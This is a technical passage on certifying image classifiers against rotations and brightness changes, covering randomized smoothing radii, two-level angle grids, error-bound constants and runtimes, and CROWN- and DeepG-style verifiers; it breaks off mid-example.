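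The grids in the paper easily meet this condition. Li and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 running time with 556 grid angles. Even if these cover the full range of ±30°, neighbouring angles are only 0.11° apart, and the outermost source points move about 0.03 pixels between them. The paper's two-endpoint bound also has twice the slack it needs, which more than covers the missing √2 on any grid, so the slip doesn't invalidate the rotation certificates. Someone who reuses the lemma on a coarse grid with only the necessary slack needs the corrected constant.

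### Which images have large constants

The sum is largest for images with sharp edges far from the centre. A pixel on an edge between black and white at d = 14 contributes 2√2 · 14 ≈ 39.6 per radian. A pixel in a soft gradient at d = 3, with a colour range of 0.02 and a brightest corner of 0.7, contributes about 0.12, or about 1/330 as much. Areas of uniform colour contribute nothing, wherever they are.

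Higher resolution also raises the constant, even if the scene stays the same. Suppose the side of an image grows sevenfold, from 32 to 224 pixels. A sharp outline then covers seven times as many pixels, each seven times as far from the centre, so its contribution grows 49-fold. Smooth shading covers 49 times as many pixels at seven times the distance, but neighbouring pixels differ by only a seventh as much, so its contribution also grows 49-fold. For grain that varies from pixel to pixel at both resolutions, the differences between neighbouring pixels don't shrink, so its contribution grows 343-fold.

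Li and colleagues' published code reflects the difference in size. Its ImageNet example divides a range of only ±10° into 10,000 steps, compared with the 556 angles for CIFAR-10.

### Why the constant is pessimistic

The factor √2 accounts for little of the excess. A source point moves diagonally only at some positions on its circle, and the factor could be 1 where the point moves along a row or column. The exact factor averages 4/π ≈ 1.27 over all directions, so using it would lower the constant by only about 10%.

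The brightness factor B loosens the bound far more. It replaces the difference between a pixel's value and its value at the grid angle, which is tiny on a fine grid. B also depends on brightness, although only contrast matters. A pattern that varies between 0.8 and 1 gets a constant five times as large as the same pattern between 0 and 0.2, even though the l2 distances between the rotated images are identical.

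For the checkerboard that alternates between 0.5 and 0.7, the constant L is about 3,000 per radian, or 52 per degree. At 0.05° from a grid angle, L alone allows a squared distance of 2.6, which is an l2 distance of 1.6. The bound on S limits the l2 distance to 0.073. The bound from L is much looser because it allows gᵢ to grow at the maximum rate from the start, whereas gᵢ is zero at its own grid angle and at first grows roughly with the square of the angle from there.

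Even the bound on S is pessimistic, because it assumes that every pixel changes as fast as its cell allows, all at the same angle. In a real image, some source points cross their cells where the slope is small, or move along an edge rather than across it.

Li and colleagues make up for the large constant by measuring gᵢ at many additional angles between the grid angles, so that L multiplies only a very small spacing. Another way would be to use the l2 distance to a grid image without squaring it. By the triangle inequality, this distance changes by at most S per degree, so the two-endpoint bound still holds, with S in place of L and no factor for brightness.

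## How is the certificate assembled for a smoothed classifier?

The certificate combines a limit on how fast the image changes as it rotates with a certified radius for each grid image. For a smoothed classifier, randomized smoothing provides these radii.

### How noise gives a certified radius

The smoothed classifier runs a base model on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Each copy is made by adding a separate random number to each pixel value, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label is pA, and the probability that it gets the runner-up is pB.

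Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier keeps its label at every image within an l2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(0.84) is about 0.80, so Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84.

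To see where the formula comes from, move the image by an l2 distance t. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the winning label loses votes if the cloud leaves the region where the base model gives that label. Nothing is known about the shape of this region, so the proof has to assume the worst one with probability pA. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary that the cloud is heading straight towards. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of the centre of the cloud at first, and σΦ⁻¹(pA) − t ahead of it after the move. The winning label therefore still has a probability of at least

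Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ).

By the same argument, every other label has a probability of at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ).

The top class remains the most probable under a perturbation of size t as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − t/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + t/σ, which rearranges to t < r, where r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)). A base classifier could attain both worst-case bounds exactly, so pA and pB alone aren't enough to certify a larger ball.

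Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in the slides for *Transformation-Specific Smoothing for Robustness Certification*, give the example of a picture that the base model labels "panda" with probability 0.80, "monkey" with 0.15 and "cat" with 0.05. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) is about −1.04, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius is 0.125 · (0.84 + 1.04) ≈ 0.235. If "panda" had a probability of 0.99 and "monkey" the remaining 0.01, the radius would be 0.58.

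The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − pA. Putting that value in place of pB gives the simpler formula

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA),

which Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, describe as slightly looser. In the panda example it gives 0.21 instead of 0.235. It gives no certificate at all unless pA is above one half.

Nobody can compute pA exactly. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that this would mean running the base model on every possible noisy image. In practice, a program runs the model on a random sample of noisy copies and replaces pA with a lower confidence limit, so the certificate holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

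A larger σ increases the radius for a given pA, but noisier copies are harder to label, so pA falls. Li and colleagues report that, for any given radius, some intermediate σ gives the highest certified accuracy. The base model also needs suitable training, because an ordinary network classifies noisy images poorly. For rotation, Li and colleagues train on images that are both rotated and noisy, and add Jeong and Shin's consistency term, which penalizes differing predictions for noisy copies of the same image.

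### Why not add noise to the angle?

An alternative to randomising thousands of pixel values is to randomise the transformation's parameter, which for rotation is a single angle. This works for brightness because adding 0.1 to every pixel and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. If someone brightens an image by 0.1 and the classifier then adds random brightness shifts with mean 0, the result is the original image with random shifts whose mean is 0.1. The radius formula then applies to the brightness shift itself, so no grid is needed. Li and colleagues call transformations that combine in this way, which also include Gaussian blur, "resolvable".

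In exact geometry, rotations combine too, since turning twice by 15° is the same as turning once by 30°. On a grid of pixels they don't, because the second rotation interpolates values that the first has already interpolated. For example, if a black image has a single white pixel right next to the central pixel, one rotation by 90° moves the white exactly onto another pixel next to the centre, which gets the value 1. If the image is instead rotated twice by 45°, the first rotation spreads the white over three pixels with values 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. The second averages these again, and the pixel that should be white gets only 0.38.

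A classifier that randomises the angle votes on randomly rotated copies of its input. If an attacker submits an image already turned by 15°, those copies have been rotated twice, while copies of the original image have been rotated only once. The two sets of images differ, so the radius formula can't extend the result of one vote to the other.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the change from a grid image to a nearby rotated image as pixel noise. For a grid angle αᵢ and any other angle θ,

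R(x, θ) = R(x, αᵢ) + δ, where δ = R(x, θ) − R(x, αᵢ).

This equation is exact because δ includes all the effects of interpolation. Pixel differences add up as brightness shifts do, so smoothing with pixel noise is valid.

### From separate balls to the whole range

Let α₁, …, α_N be the grid angles and rᵢ the certified radius of the smoothed classifier at R(x, αᵢ). Let E be the interpolation error, the largest l2 distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest grid image:

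E = max over θ of minᵢ ‖R(x, θ) − R(x, αᵢ)‖.

Corollary 2 in the paper by Li and colleagues states that if the smoothed classifier labels every grid image y, and E is smaller than the smallest rᵢ, then the classifier also outputs y at every angle in the range.

For any angle θ in the range, some grid image R(x, αᵢ) lies within a distance E of R(x, θ), by the definition of E. Since E is smaller than rᵢ, R(x, θ) lies inside the ball of radius rᵢ around that grid image, where every image gets the label y.

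The corollary compares the largest interpolation error in the range with the smallest radius, which is stricter than necessary. For an angle between αᵢ and αᵢ₊₁, it is enough for the error within that gap to be below both rᵢ and rᵢ₊₁. Suppose the error is 0.15 near 0°, where the radii are 0.40, and 0.08 near 30°, where the radii are 0.12. The corollary doesn't apply, because 0.15 exceeds 0.12, but checking each gap separately succeeds.

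### The two-level grid

To bound E, Li and colleagues use two grids. The coarse grid has N angles from a to b with spacing H = (b − a)/(N − 1), and the smoothed classifier runs only at these angles. Each gap between two neighboring coarse angles contains n fine angles γ₁, …, γₙ, including both ends, with spacing h = H/(n − 1). At each fine angle, a program only rotates the image and measures the squared l2 distances gᵢ and gᵢ₊₁ between the result and the images rotated to the two ends of the gap.

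The constant L, computed from the pixel values, limits how much gᵢ and gᵢ₊₁ change per degree. The certificate needs an upper limit on these distances, so the two-endpoint bound now adds its slack instead of subtracting it. For any angle θ between two neighbouring fine angles γⱼ and γⱼ₊₁, it gives

gᵢ(θ) ≤ (gᵢ(γⱼ) + gᵢ(γⱼ₊₁))/2 + Lh/2.

The same bound holds for gᵢ₊₁. Only the nearer coarse image matters, so the smaller of the two bounds is enough. The largest value over all the fine steps then bounds the squared interpolation error in the gap:

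Mᵢ = ½ · maxⱼ min{ gᵢ(γⱼ) + gᵢ(γⱼ₊₁), gᵢ₊₁(γⱼ) + gᵢ₊₁(γⱼ₊₁) } + Lh/2.

With M for the largest Mᵢ, the interpolation error E is at most √M.

The paper's main text gives the slack as Lh (equation 27), twice the necessary amount. The appendix's part on scaling gives the correct value, Lh/2 (equation 493), but the pseudocode uses Lh. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023), a dissertation that includes the same work, also gives Lh. Correcting both this factor and the missing √2 in the constant L makes the slack about 29% smaller than published.

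A more dangerous trap is that the paper uses M first for a bound on E and later for a bound on E². If M is 0.01 in the second sense, E can be as large as 0.1. A program that compared a certified radius of 0.05 with M instead of √M would issue an unproven certificate.

### What the second grid saves

Each coarse angle can take up to 10,000 runs of the base model, whereas a fine angle takes one rotation and two distance measurements. With 556 coarse angles and 200 fine angles per gap, the base model runs at most 5.6 million times. Running the smoothed classifier at all of the roughly 110,000 fine angles would take up to 1.1 billion runs. The distances also don't depend on the classifier, so M can be computed once per image and reused for every model.

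The simple bound SH/2, where S is the largest l2 distance the image can move per degree, does not require fine angles. In their slides, Li and colleagues sketch the argument with this bound before introducing the second grid.

The 32 × 32 checkerboard alternating between 0.5 and 0.7 has S ≈ 1.46 per degree and L ≈ 52 per degree. The table gives the number of angles at which the smoothed classifier must run to keep the bound on E at or below 0.1 from −30° to 30°. The two-grid rows use 200 fine angles per gap and assume the measured distances are as large as S permits.

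| Bound on the interpolation error | Angles for the classifier |
|---|---|
| One grid, squared distances, constant L | about 156,000 |
| Two grids, squared distances, as published | about 1,260 |
| Two grids, squared distances, corrected constant and slack | about 980 |
| One grid, SH/2 | about 440 |
| Two grids, plain distances, constant S | about 440 |

The second grid saves a factor of more than 100 as long as the bound relies on L. But the simple bound needs fewer than half as many angles as the corrected two-level bound, and it doesn't need a fine grid. The two-level bound needs more angles because its slack, Lh/2, is part of a squared distance. After taking the square root, the slack shrinks only with √h, so making it small takes many fine angles.

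The simple bound assumes the image always moves at the full speed S, but measured distances show when it moves more slowly. The last row combines the two ideas by measuring plain l2 distances at the fine angles, which gives a slack of only Sh/2. For an image that moves at half the speed S, this version would need about 220 coarse angles, compared with 440 for the simple bound.

### The procedure step by step

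The pipeline of Li and colleagues first bounds the interpolation error without using the classifier, then runs the classifier at the coarse angles:

1. Choose the range of angles, the noise level σ, and the numbers N and n.
2. Rotate the image to every coarse angle, black out everything outside the central circle, and compute L from the pixel values.
3. Rotate the image to every fine angle, measure its squared distances to the two neighbouring coarse images, and compute M. Set the tolerance T to √M.
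4. Go to the first coarse angle. Make a batch of noisy copies of the rotated image, run the base model on them, and count how many get the correct label.
5. From all the copies tested so far at this angle, compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability of the correct label. The certified radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p).
6. If this radius exceeds T, move on to the next coarse angle. If it doesn't, test another batch and return to step 5.
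7. If the radius still doesn't exceed T when the number of copies reaches a fixed limit, such as 10,000, stop without a certificate.
8. If every coarse angle passes, issue the certificate.

Steps 4 to 7 are what Li and colleagues call progressive sampling. It saves time because the certificate requires only that each radius exceeds T, not an accurate value for it. If T is 0.1 and σ is 0.25, the radius is large enough once p exceeds Φ(0.4) ≈ 0.66. If all 256 copies in the first batch get the correct label, p is about 0.95 at the paper's confidence level with 556 angles. The radius is then at least 0.41, and the remaining 9,744 copies are unnecessary. The procedure repeats the test after each batch at the same confidence level, which weakens the stated confidence unless one corrects for the repetition.

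Progressive sampling uses few noisy copies at angles where the vote is clear and more where it is close. Using fewer copies for every image would be a simpler way to save time, but *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* argues that such a uniform cut reduces the radii unpredictably because it ignores how much the inputs differ.

Stopping at the first failure also saves time on images that can't get a certificate. The loop starts at one end of the range, which is probably a good place to look for failures. Li and colleagues designed one of their attacks on the assumption that the angles that fool a classifier tend to lie near the ends.

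### Rotation with brightness changes and pixel noise

To certify against a brightness shift as well as a rotation, Li and colleagues add a second source of randomness to the smoothed classifier. Each noisy copy of the image gets independent noise on each pixel, with standard deviation σ, plus one random number added to all its pixels, with standard deviation σ_b.

Treating the brightness shift as ordinary pixel noise would not work. Adding 0.2 to all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image moves it by an l2 distance of 0.2 · √3072 ≈ 11, far beyond any realistic certified radius. With its own noise, the shift counts as a single number, which the proof measures in units of σ_b. The label is safe for a pixel change δ and a brightness shift b together if

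√( (‖δ‖/σ)² + (b/σ_b)² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Multiplying by σ turns the right-hand side into the usual certified radius. Every rotated image in the range lies within E of a grid image, so the certificate covers all brightness shifts up to b₀ in either direction if every radius rᵢ satisfies

rᵢ > √( E² + (σ/σ_b)² · b₀² ).

The printed corollary states its condition on the label probabilities for the unrotated image, but the proof needs it at every grid image.

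An additional pixel change of l2 size up to ρ can move the image at most ρ further from the grid image. By the triangle inequality, replacing E with E + ρ is enough:

rᵢ > √( (E + ρ)² + (σ/σ_b)² · b₀² ).

Suppose E = 0.1, σ = 0.25, σ_b = 0.5, b₀ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.05. The required radius rises from 0.1 for rotation alone to √(0.15² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.18. With the simpler radius formula, the correct label then needs a probability above 0.76, instead of 0.66, at every grid angle. Only the noise and the tolerance T change in the procedure, and the bound on the interpolation error stays the same.

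Adding brightness takes little extra computation because it needs no grid. A second transformation that interpolates, such as scaling, would need its own grid, and the classifier would have to run at every combination of angle and scale. With 556 values of each, that is about 309,000 grid images instead of 556.

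## What does a finer grid cost, and what does it buy?

A finer grid lowers the bound on the interpolation error, so more images can pass certification. Li and colleagues measured the gain on 500 CIFAR-10 images, under rotations of up to 10° either way combined with brightness changes of up to 10%. They varied the number of coarse angles at which the smoothed classifier runs (N), the number of fine angles in each gap (n), and the noise level (σ). The last three columns give certified accuracy, with the average certification time per image in brackets.

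| N | n | Average error bound √M | Time for the bound | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.050 | 22.50 s | 70.2% (62.32 s) | 65.2% (86.60 s) | 61.2% (53.73 s) |
| 556 | 200 | 0.131 | 1.97 s | 42.0% (490.21 s) | 59.2% (93.19 s) | 60.4% (86.60 s) |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.322 | 1.90 s | 1.2% (6.18 s) | 12.6% (16.64 s) | 29.2% (25.77 s) |
| 56 | 200 | 0.499 | 0.27 s | 0.0% (5.22 s) | 1.2% (5.68 s) | 3.4% (8.49 s) |
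| Clean accuracy | | | | 83.0% | 79.2% | 79.6% |

The time of 86.60 s appears twice, possibly through a copying slip.

The best noise level depends on the grid. With the tightest bound, certified accuracy is highest at the lowest noise level, where it reaches 70.2%. With 200 fine angles per gap, the best result is 60.4%, at the highest noise level. The extra fine angles therefore raise the best certified accuracy by almost ten percentage points. They add about 20 seconds of image rotation, but the classifier takes less time.

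The grids in the two middle rows each have about 112,000 rotations, and each bound takes about two seconds to compute. The bounds still differ widely, at 0.131 and 0.322, because one grid has ten times as many coarse angles as the other.

### Two terms explain all four bounds

This arithmetic is reconstructed from the printed averages and does not appear in the paper. The squared bound M is roughly D² plus the slack, where D is the true l2 distance from the middle of a gap to the nearest coarse image. D is proportional to the gap's width, so it shrinks as 1/(N − 1). The slack is proportional to the step between fine angles, so it shrinks as 1/((N − 1)(n − 1)).

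Let s be the slack for N = 556 and n = 200. Going from 200 to 2,000 fine angles makes the steps 1,999/199 ≈ 10.05 times smaller, so the first two rows of the table give

D² + s/10.05 = 0.050² = 0.00250

D² + s = 0.131² = 0.01716.

Subtracting one from the other gives s ≈ 0.0163. That leaves D² ≈ 0.00088, or D ≈ 0.030.

We can predict the other two rows from these two numbers. With 56 coarse angles instead of 556, each gap between angles is 555/55 ≈ 10.09 times as wide. The slack grows by the same factor, and D² grows by its square, about 102.

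| N | n | D² | Slack | Predicted √M | Reported √M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 | 2,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | used for the fit | 0.050 |
| 556 | 200 | 0.0009 | 0.0163 | used for the fit | 0.131 |
| 56 | 2,000 | 0.0895 | 0.0164 | 0.325 | 0.322 |
| 56 | 200 | 0.0895 | 0.1643 | 0.504 | 0.499 |

Both predictions are about 1% too high, which the rounding of 0.050 alone could explain.

The fitted numbers are also physically plausible. With 556 angles over 20°, the middle of a gap is 0.018° from the nearest coarse angle, so a distance of 0.030 means a typical image moves by about 1.65 per degree, compared with a bound on S of 1.46 for the grey checkerboard. If the program uses the published slack Lh, the fit implies an L of about 90 per degree, compared with 52 for the checkerboard. Confusing degrees with radians would have changed L by a factor of 57, so the program probably converts its units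 correctly.

Slack makes up 95% of the squared bound at n = 200 and 65% at n = 2,000. Correcting the published constant and slack would lower the bound only from 0.131 to 0.111 at n = 200 and from 0.050 to 0.045 at n = 2,000. Measuring plain distances instead of squared ones would lower it much more. Even if the value of S from the pixel formula were three times the image's actual speed, the slack at n = 200 would be below 0.0005. The bound would then be about 0.030 after two seconds of rotation, while the published method takes 22 seconds to reach 0.050.

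Li and colleagues ran the same experiment on MNIST digits, with scaling of up to 50% and brightness changes of up to 50%:

| N | n | Average error bound √M | Time for the bound | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.09 | σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 500 | 0.064 | 10.52 s | 97.2% (92.36 s) | 97.4% (76.25 s) | 96.6% (67.44 s) |
| 2,500 | 50 | 0.163 | 0.90 s | 18.8% (157.48 s) | 97.0% (217.97 s) | 95.0% (97.91 s) |
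| 250 | 500 | 0.441 | 0.74 s | 0.0% (0.80 s) | 6.0% (4.91 s) | 16.2% (12.48 s) |
| 250 | 50 | 0.641 | 0.13 s | 0.0% (0.79 s) | 0.0% (0.71 s) | 0.6% (1.60 s) |
| Clean accuracy | | | | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

Fitting the first two rows gives a distance of 0.041 and a slack of 0.025 at n = 50. The two-term formula then predicts 0.437 and 0.645 for the other two rows, again within about 1% of the reported values. It therefore also works for a different transformation and set of images.

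### The largest radius that sampling can certify

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05 and n fixed at 2,000, reducing N from 556 to 56 lowers certified accuracy from 70.2% to 1.2% because the certified radius has a ceiling.

Suppose the base model labels all k noisy copies of an image correctly. That doesn't prove that it labels every possible copy correctly. If its true probability of the correct label were p, it would get k correct labels in a row with probability pᵏ. The lower confidence limit is the p at which this probability equals the permitted error α:

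p = α^(1/k).

With 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.1%, p is 0.99931, and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) is 3.2σ. No image can get a larger radius from that many copies, however robust the classifier is. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues is slightly stricter, because it divides the 0.1% among all the coarse angles. For 556 angles this gives the following ceilings:

| Noisy copies per angle | Largest radius | At σ = 0.05 |
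|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16σ | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 2.22σ | 0.111 |
| 10,000 | 3.01σ | 0.150 |
| 100,000 | 3.65σ | 0.182 |

With 56 coarse angles, a typical image has a true distance D of 0.30, twice the ceiling at σ = 0.05. The certificate would fail even with no slack, so adding fine angles can't help. Adding noisy copies isn't practical either, since a radius of 0.30 would take about 11 billion of them at each angle. Six of the 500 images (1.2%) do pass, presumably because they have little contrast and so change less when rotated.

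More noise raises the ceiling. At σ = 0.12, the ceiling for this grid is about 0.37, which is above the average bound of 0.322, and 29.2% of the images pass. The coarsest grid has an average bound of 0.499, which is above the ceiling at all three noise levels. More noise has a larger effect in the second row of the MNIST table, where the average bound is 0.163. The ceiling rises from 0.149 at σ = 0.05, just below that bound, to 0.27 at σ = 0.09, and certified accuracy rises from 18.8% to 97.0%.

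The ceiling comes from sampling. Newer work on smoothing, such as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025), still relies on sampling.

Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, report that using 10 to 100 times fewer copies commonly reduces the radius by only about 20%. This could be worthwhile for a rotation certificate, because a radius 20% smaller requires gaps 20% narrower, and so about 25% more angles, but each angle needs at most a tenth as many copies. Using fewer copies is less worthwhile near the ceiling on the radius, which falls by 26% when the copies drop from 10,000 to 1,000 and by 62% when they drop to 100. Progressive sampling also already provides part of the saving.

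### The smallest workable grid

The fit also gives the smallest number of coarse angles that can certify a typical image at σ = 0.05. The distance is 0.030 at N = 556, so for other grids it is about 16.5/(N − 1). Setting this equal to the simple ceiling of 0.16 gives N ≈ 104. Dividing the error probability among the angles and allowing for the brightness change raises the minimum to about 111.

Such a grid would work only if there were no slack and the base model labelled all 10,000 copies correctly at every angle. With slack, the minimum is about 133 coarse angles for n = 2,000 and about 440 for n = 200. The grid of 556 angles is therefore not far above the minimum at n = 200, where certified accuracy is only 42.0%.

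For larger N, the squared bound from the fit is approximately

M ≈ (16.5/N)² + 1,800/(N · n).

Doubling N alone divides the first term by four but the second only by two. Halving the bound √M takes twice as many coarse angles and twice as many fine angles in each gap, or four times as many rotations in total.

Further refinement has limited benefit. Attacks in the same setting already reduce this classifier's accuracy to 76.0%, so even a perfect error bound could raise the certified accuracy of 70.2% by at most 5.8 percentage points.

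### Why a looser bound can take longer

At σ = 0.05, certification takes 62 seconds per image with the bound of 0.050 and 490 seconds with the bound of 0.131. Both cases use the same number of coarse angles, but the second takes longer because each angle needs more noisy copies.

The radius must exceed the tolerance T, which combines the interpolation error with the brightness change. With the paper's brightness noise of 0.2, T is about 0.056 for the tighter bound, so the correct label must have a proven probability of 0.87. Proving this takes 94 copies if the base model labels all of them correctly. For the looser bound, T is 0.133 and the required probability is 0.996, which takes at least 3,450 copies. The program processes copies in batches of 256, so each angle takes at least one batch with the tighter bound and at least 14 with the looser one.

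We can estimate the time per batch from the coarsest grid. No image passes on that grid at σ = 0.05, so the program stops at the first angle after about 40 batches. This takes 5.22 seconds on average, or about 0.13 seconds per batch. An image that passes all 556 angles therefore takes at least 73 seconds with the tighter bound and 17 minutes with the looser one.

Only some images pass, and most of the others stop early. If every failing image stopped at the first angle, the average times would be about 53 and 430 seconds. The reported averages are somewhat higher, at 62 and 490 seconds, as expected if some images need extra batches or fail later in the range.

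Certification is fast again when the bound is very loose, because nearly every image fails immediately. The 6.18 seconds in the third row reflect these early failures, so a benchmark that reported only average times would make that grid look the most efficient of the first three.

### Running times in 2021

Without early stopping, the 5.56 million classifier runs for N = 556, 10,000 at each coarse angle, would take about 48 minutes per image at 0.13 seconds per batch. Progressive sampling reduces the average to about a minute. Li and colleagues report these average times per image, measured with a 24-core processor and a single Tesla T4 graphics card:

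| Images and angles | Rotation only | With brightness | With brightness and pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±50° | 20.1 s | 31.4 s | 35.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 52.8 s | 62.3 s | 132.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° | 141.0 s | 157.0 s | 520.2 s |
| ImageNet, ±30° | 2,358.1 s | 2,475.6 s | 3,463.8 s |

The brightness range is ±10% in the second row and ±20% in the others. The pixel noise has an l2 size of up to 0.05.

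On CIFAR-10, a range three times as wide takes 2.7 times as long, which suggests that both ranges use the same grid spacing. The example commands that Li and colleagues publish with their code, which set 10,000 steps and a range of ±10°, also suggest this. If the steps divide the full circle, 556 of them cover 20°, which matches the N in the table, and 1,667 cover 60°. At 0.13 seconds per batch, the average times would be 53 seconds for ±10° and 140 seconds for ±30°, almost exactly as reported. If so, the ImageNet example for ±10° also uses about 556 coarse angles, not 10,000.

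The agreement also suggests that the reported times don't include computing the error bound, which takes another 22.5 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at n = 2,000.

Allowing pixel noise as well nearly doubles the tolerance on CIFAR-10 at ±10°, from 0.056 to 0.103, without adding any grid angles. However, each angle then needs at least three batches instead of one, and the average time roughly doubles.

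Certifying one ImageNet image takes 39 minutes, so certifying 500 in sequence would take almost two weeks. The images are larger, the network takes longer to run on them, and the noise level σ is 0.5, ten times the level used for CIFAR-10. More noise is necessary because larger images move further for each degree of rotation. With this much noise, the radius can be at most about 1.5. The noise also lowers clean accuracy to 46.2%, compared with 74.4% for the undefended network.

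### Every further parameter multiplies the grid

A grid over angle and scale has to cover every combination of the two, and a third parameter multiplies it again. With 556 values for each parameter and a single batch of noisy copies for each grid image, the minimum classifier time on the same hardware grows as follows:

| Parameters | Grid images | Minimum time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 556 | 73 s |
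| 2 | 309,136 | 11 hours |
| 3 | 172 million | 260 days |

These figures are still too low if the tolerance stays the same. An image between grid points can now differ from the nearest one in both angle and scale, and by the triangle inequality the two distances can add up. Giving each parameter half of the tolerance means halving both spacings, which quadruples the grid to 1.2 million images. With three parameters, each spacing is divided by three, so the grid grows by a factor of 27 and the minimum time rises to 19 years.

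The error bound also takes far more computation with a second parameter. With 556 coarse and 2,000 fine values per parameter, it requires about 1.1 million transformed images for one parameter and about 1.2 trillion for two. At the CIFAR-10 speed of roughly 20 microseconds per transformed image, computing the two-parameter bound for a single input image would take more than nine months.

Bachoc and colleagues show that this growth is partly unavoidable. For a function of d parameters with Lipschitz constant L, a plain grid needs about (L/ε)ᵈ evaluations to find the maximum within ε, and no method does better on the hardest functions. Certifying an answer can be much harder than finding it. If the function is constant, the first evaluation finds the maximum, but proving that it is the maximum takes essentially the whole grid.

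The number of angles needed depends on the integral of 1/m over the range of angles, where m is the margin. With d parameters, this becomes the integral of 1/mᵈ over the parameter range. If the margin is equally small everywhere, halving it multiplies the work by 2ᵈ. If it is small at only one point and rises steadily in all directions, halving the minimum adds a roughly constant amount of work. Splitting cells only where necessary can therefore save far more work with two or three parameters than with one.

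A smoothed classifier benefits less from this because the theorem assumes exact evaluations, while smoothing estimates probabilities. The ceiling on the radius also limits the gap between angles, even where the classifier is never wrong. At σ = 0.05 and a speed of 1.65 per degree, a ceiling of 0.15 allows gaps of at most 0.18°, so a range of 20° needs about 110 angles, however large the true margin is.

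## How do network verifiers use the same idea on single pixels?

Network verifiers work on an ordinary network without added noise, so their proofs have no error probability, unlike those for a smoothed classifier. Over each sub-interval of angles, two linear functions of the angle bound each pixel's value from below and above. The verifier tries to prove that the network gives the right label to every image within these linear pixel bounds.

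### Why sloping lines

Fixed limits on each pixel, meaning its lowest and highest values in the sub-interval, are simpler than lines but lose information about how pixels change together. Suppose the margin is one pixel minus another, and t runs from 0 to 1 across the sub-interval. If the first pixel lies between 0.4 + 0.3t and 0.5 + 0.3t, and the second between 0.2 + 0.3t and 0.3 + 0.3t, the margin is always at least 0.1 because the bounds on both pixels rise at the same rate. With fixed limits, the first pixel can be as low as 0.4 and the second as high as 0.6, so the margin could be −0.2 and the proof fails.

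Balunović and colleagues compared the two kinds of enclosure in 2019, using the same verifier. For rotations of MNIST digits by up to 30° either way, fixed limits certified 7.1% of the correctly classified images and sloping lines certified 87.8%. For rotations of CIFAR-10 images by up to 10° either way, fixed limits certified 28.4% and sloping lines 87.8%.

### From pixels to the margin

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, a standard way to carry linear bounds through a network. CROWN starts at the output, with the score of the correct label minus the score of one other label, and works back towards the pixels. *Certified but Private* (2026) breaks this backward pass into two alternating steps, one for the activation functions and one for the linear layers.

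The first step replaces each activation function with straight lines. Suppose a ReLU unit has an input z between l and u. If both limits are positive, the output is z, and if both are negative, it is 0. Otherwise the function has a bend in its range, and CROWN encloses it. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024) gives the two lines as

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

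where α is any number from 0 to 1. For an input between −1 and 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 it gives 0.75, although the true output is 0. This error grows with the range of z, so loose pixel bounds also make the bounds inside the network looser.

To get a lower bound on the score difference, CROWN uses the lower line for every unit with a positive weight and the upper line for every unit with a negative weight. The second step substitutes the formula of the linear layer that produced the units' inputs. After repeating both steps for all layers, CROWN has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the score difference. Replacing each pixel with one of its two lines, chosen by the same rule, leaves

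score difference ≥ Aθ + B.

A straight line has its lowest point at one end of the sub-interval, so if Aθ + B is positive at both ends, the correct label beats the other one at every angle between them. The verifier repeats this for each remaining label. It also needs the limits l and u for every unit, which it gets by running the same backward pass from each earlier layer.

This approach is still in use. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), combines this kind of propagation with branch and bound. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, it splits the problem into cases, such as a unit's input being positive or negative, and bounds each case separately.

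### DeepG: fit a line, then move it

DeepG, the 2019 tool by Balunović and colleagues, computes the linear pixel bounds in three steps. Their worked example is the digit pixel from the first section, whose value falls from nearly white at 0° to 0.30 at 45°. They treat this whole range of angles as one sub-interval.

The first step computes the pixel's value at a few random angles and fits a line below these samples. Among all lines that stay at or below every sample, DeepG picks the one with the smallest average distance to them. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. For five samples the answer is 1.07 − 0.90φ, with the angle φ in radians:

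| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Residual | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |

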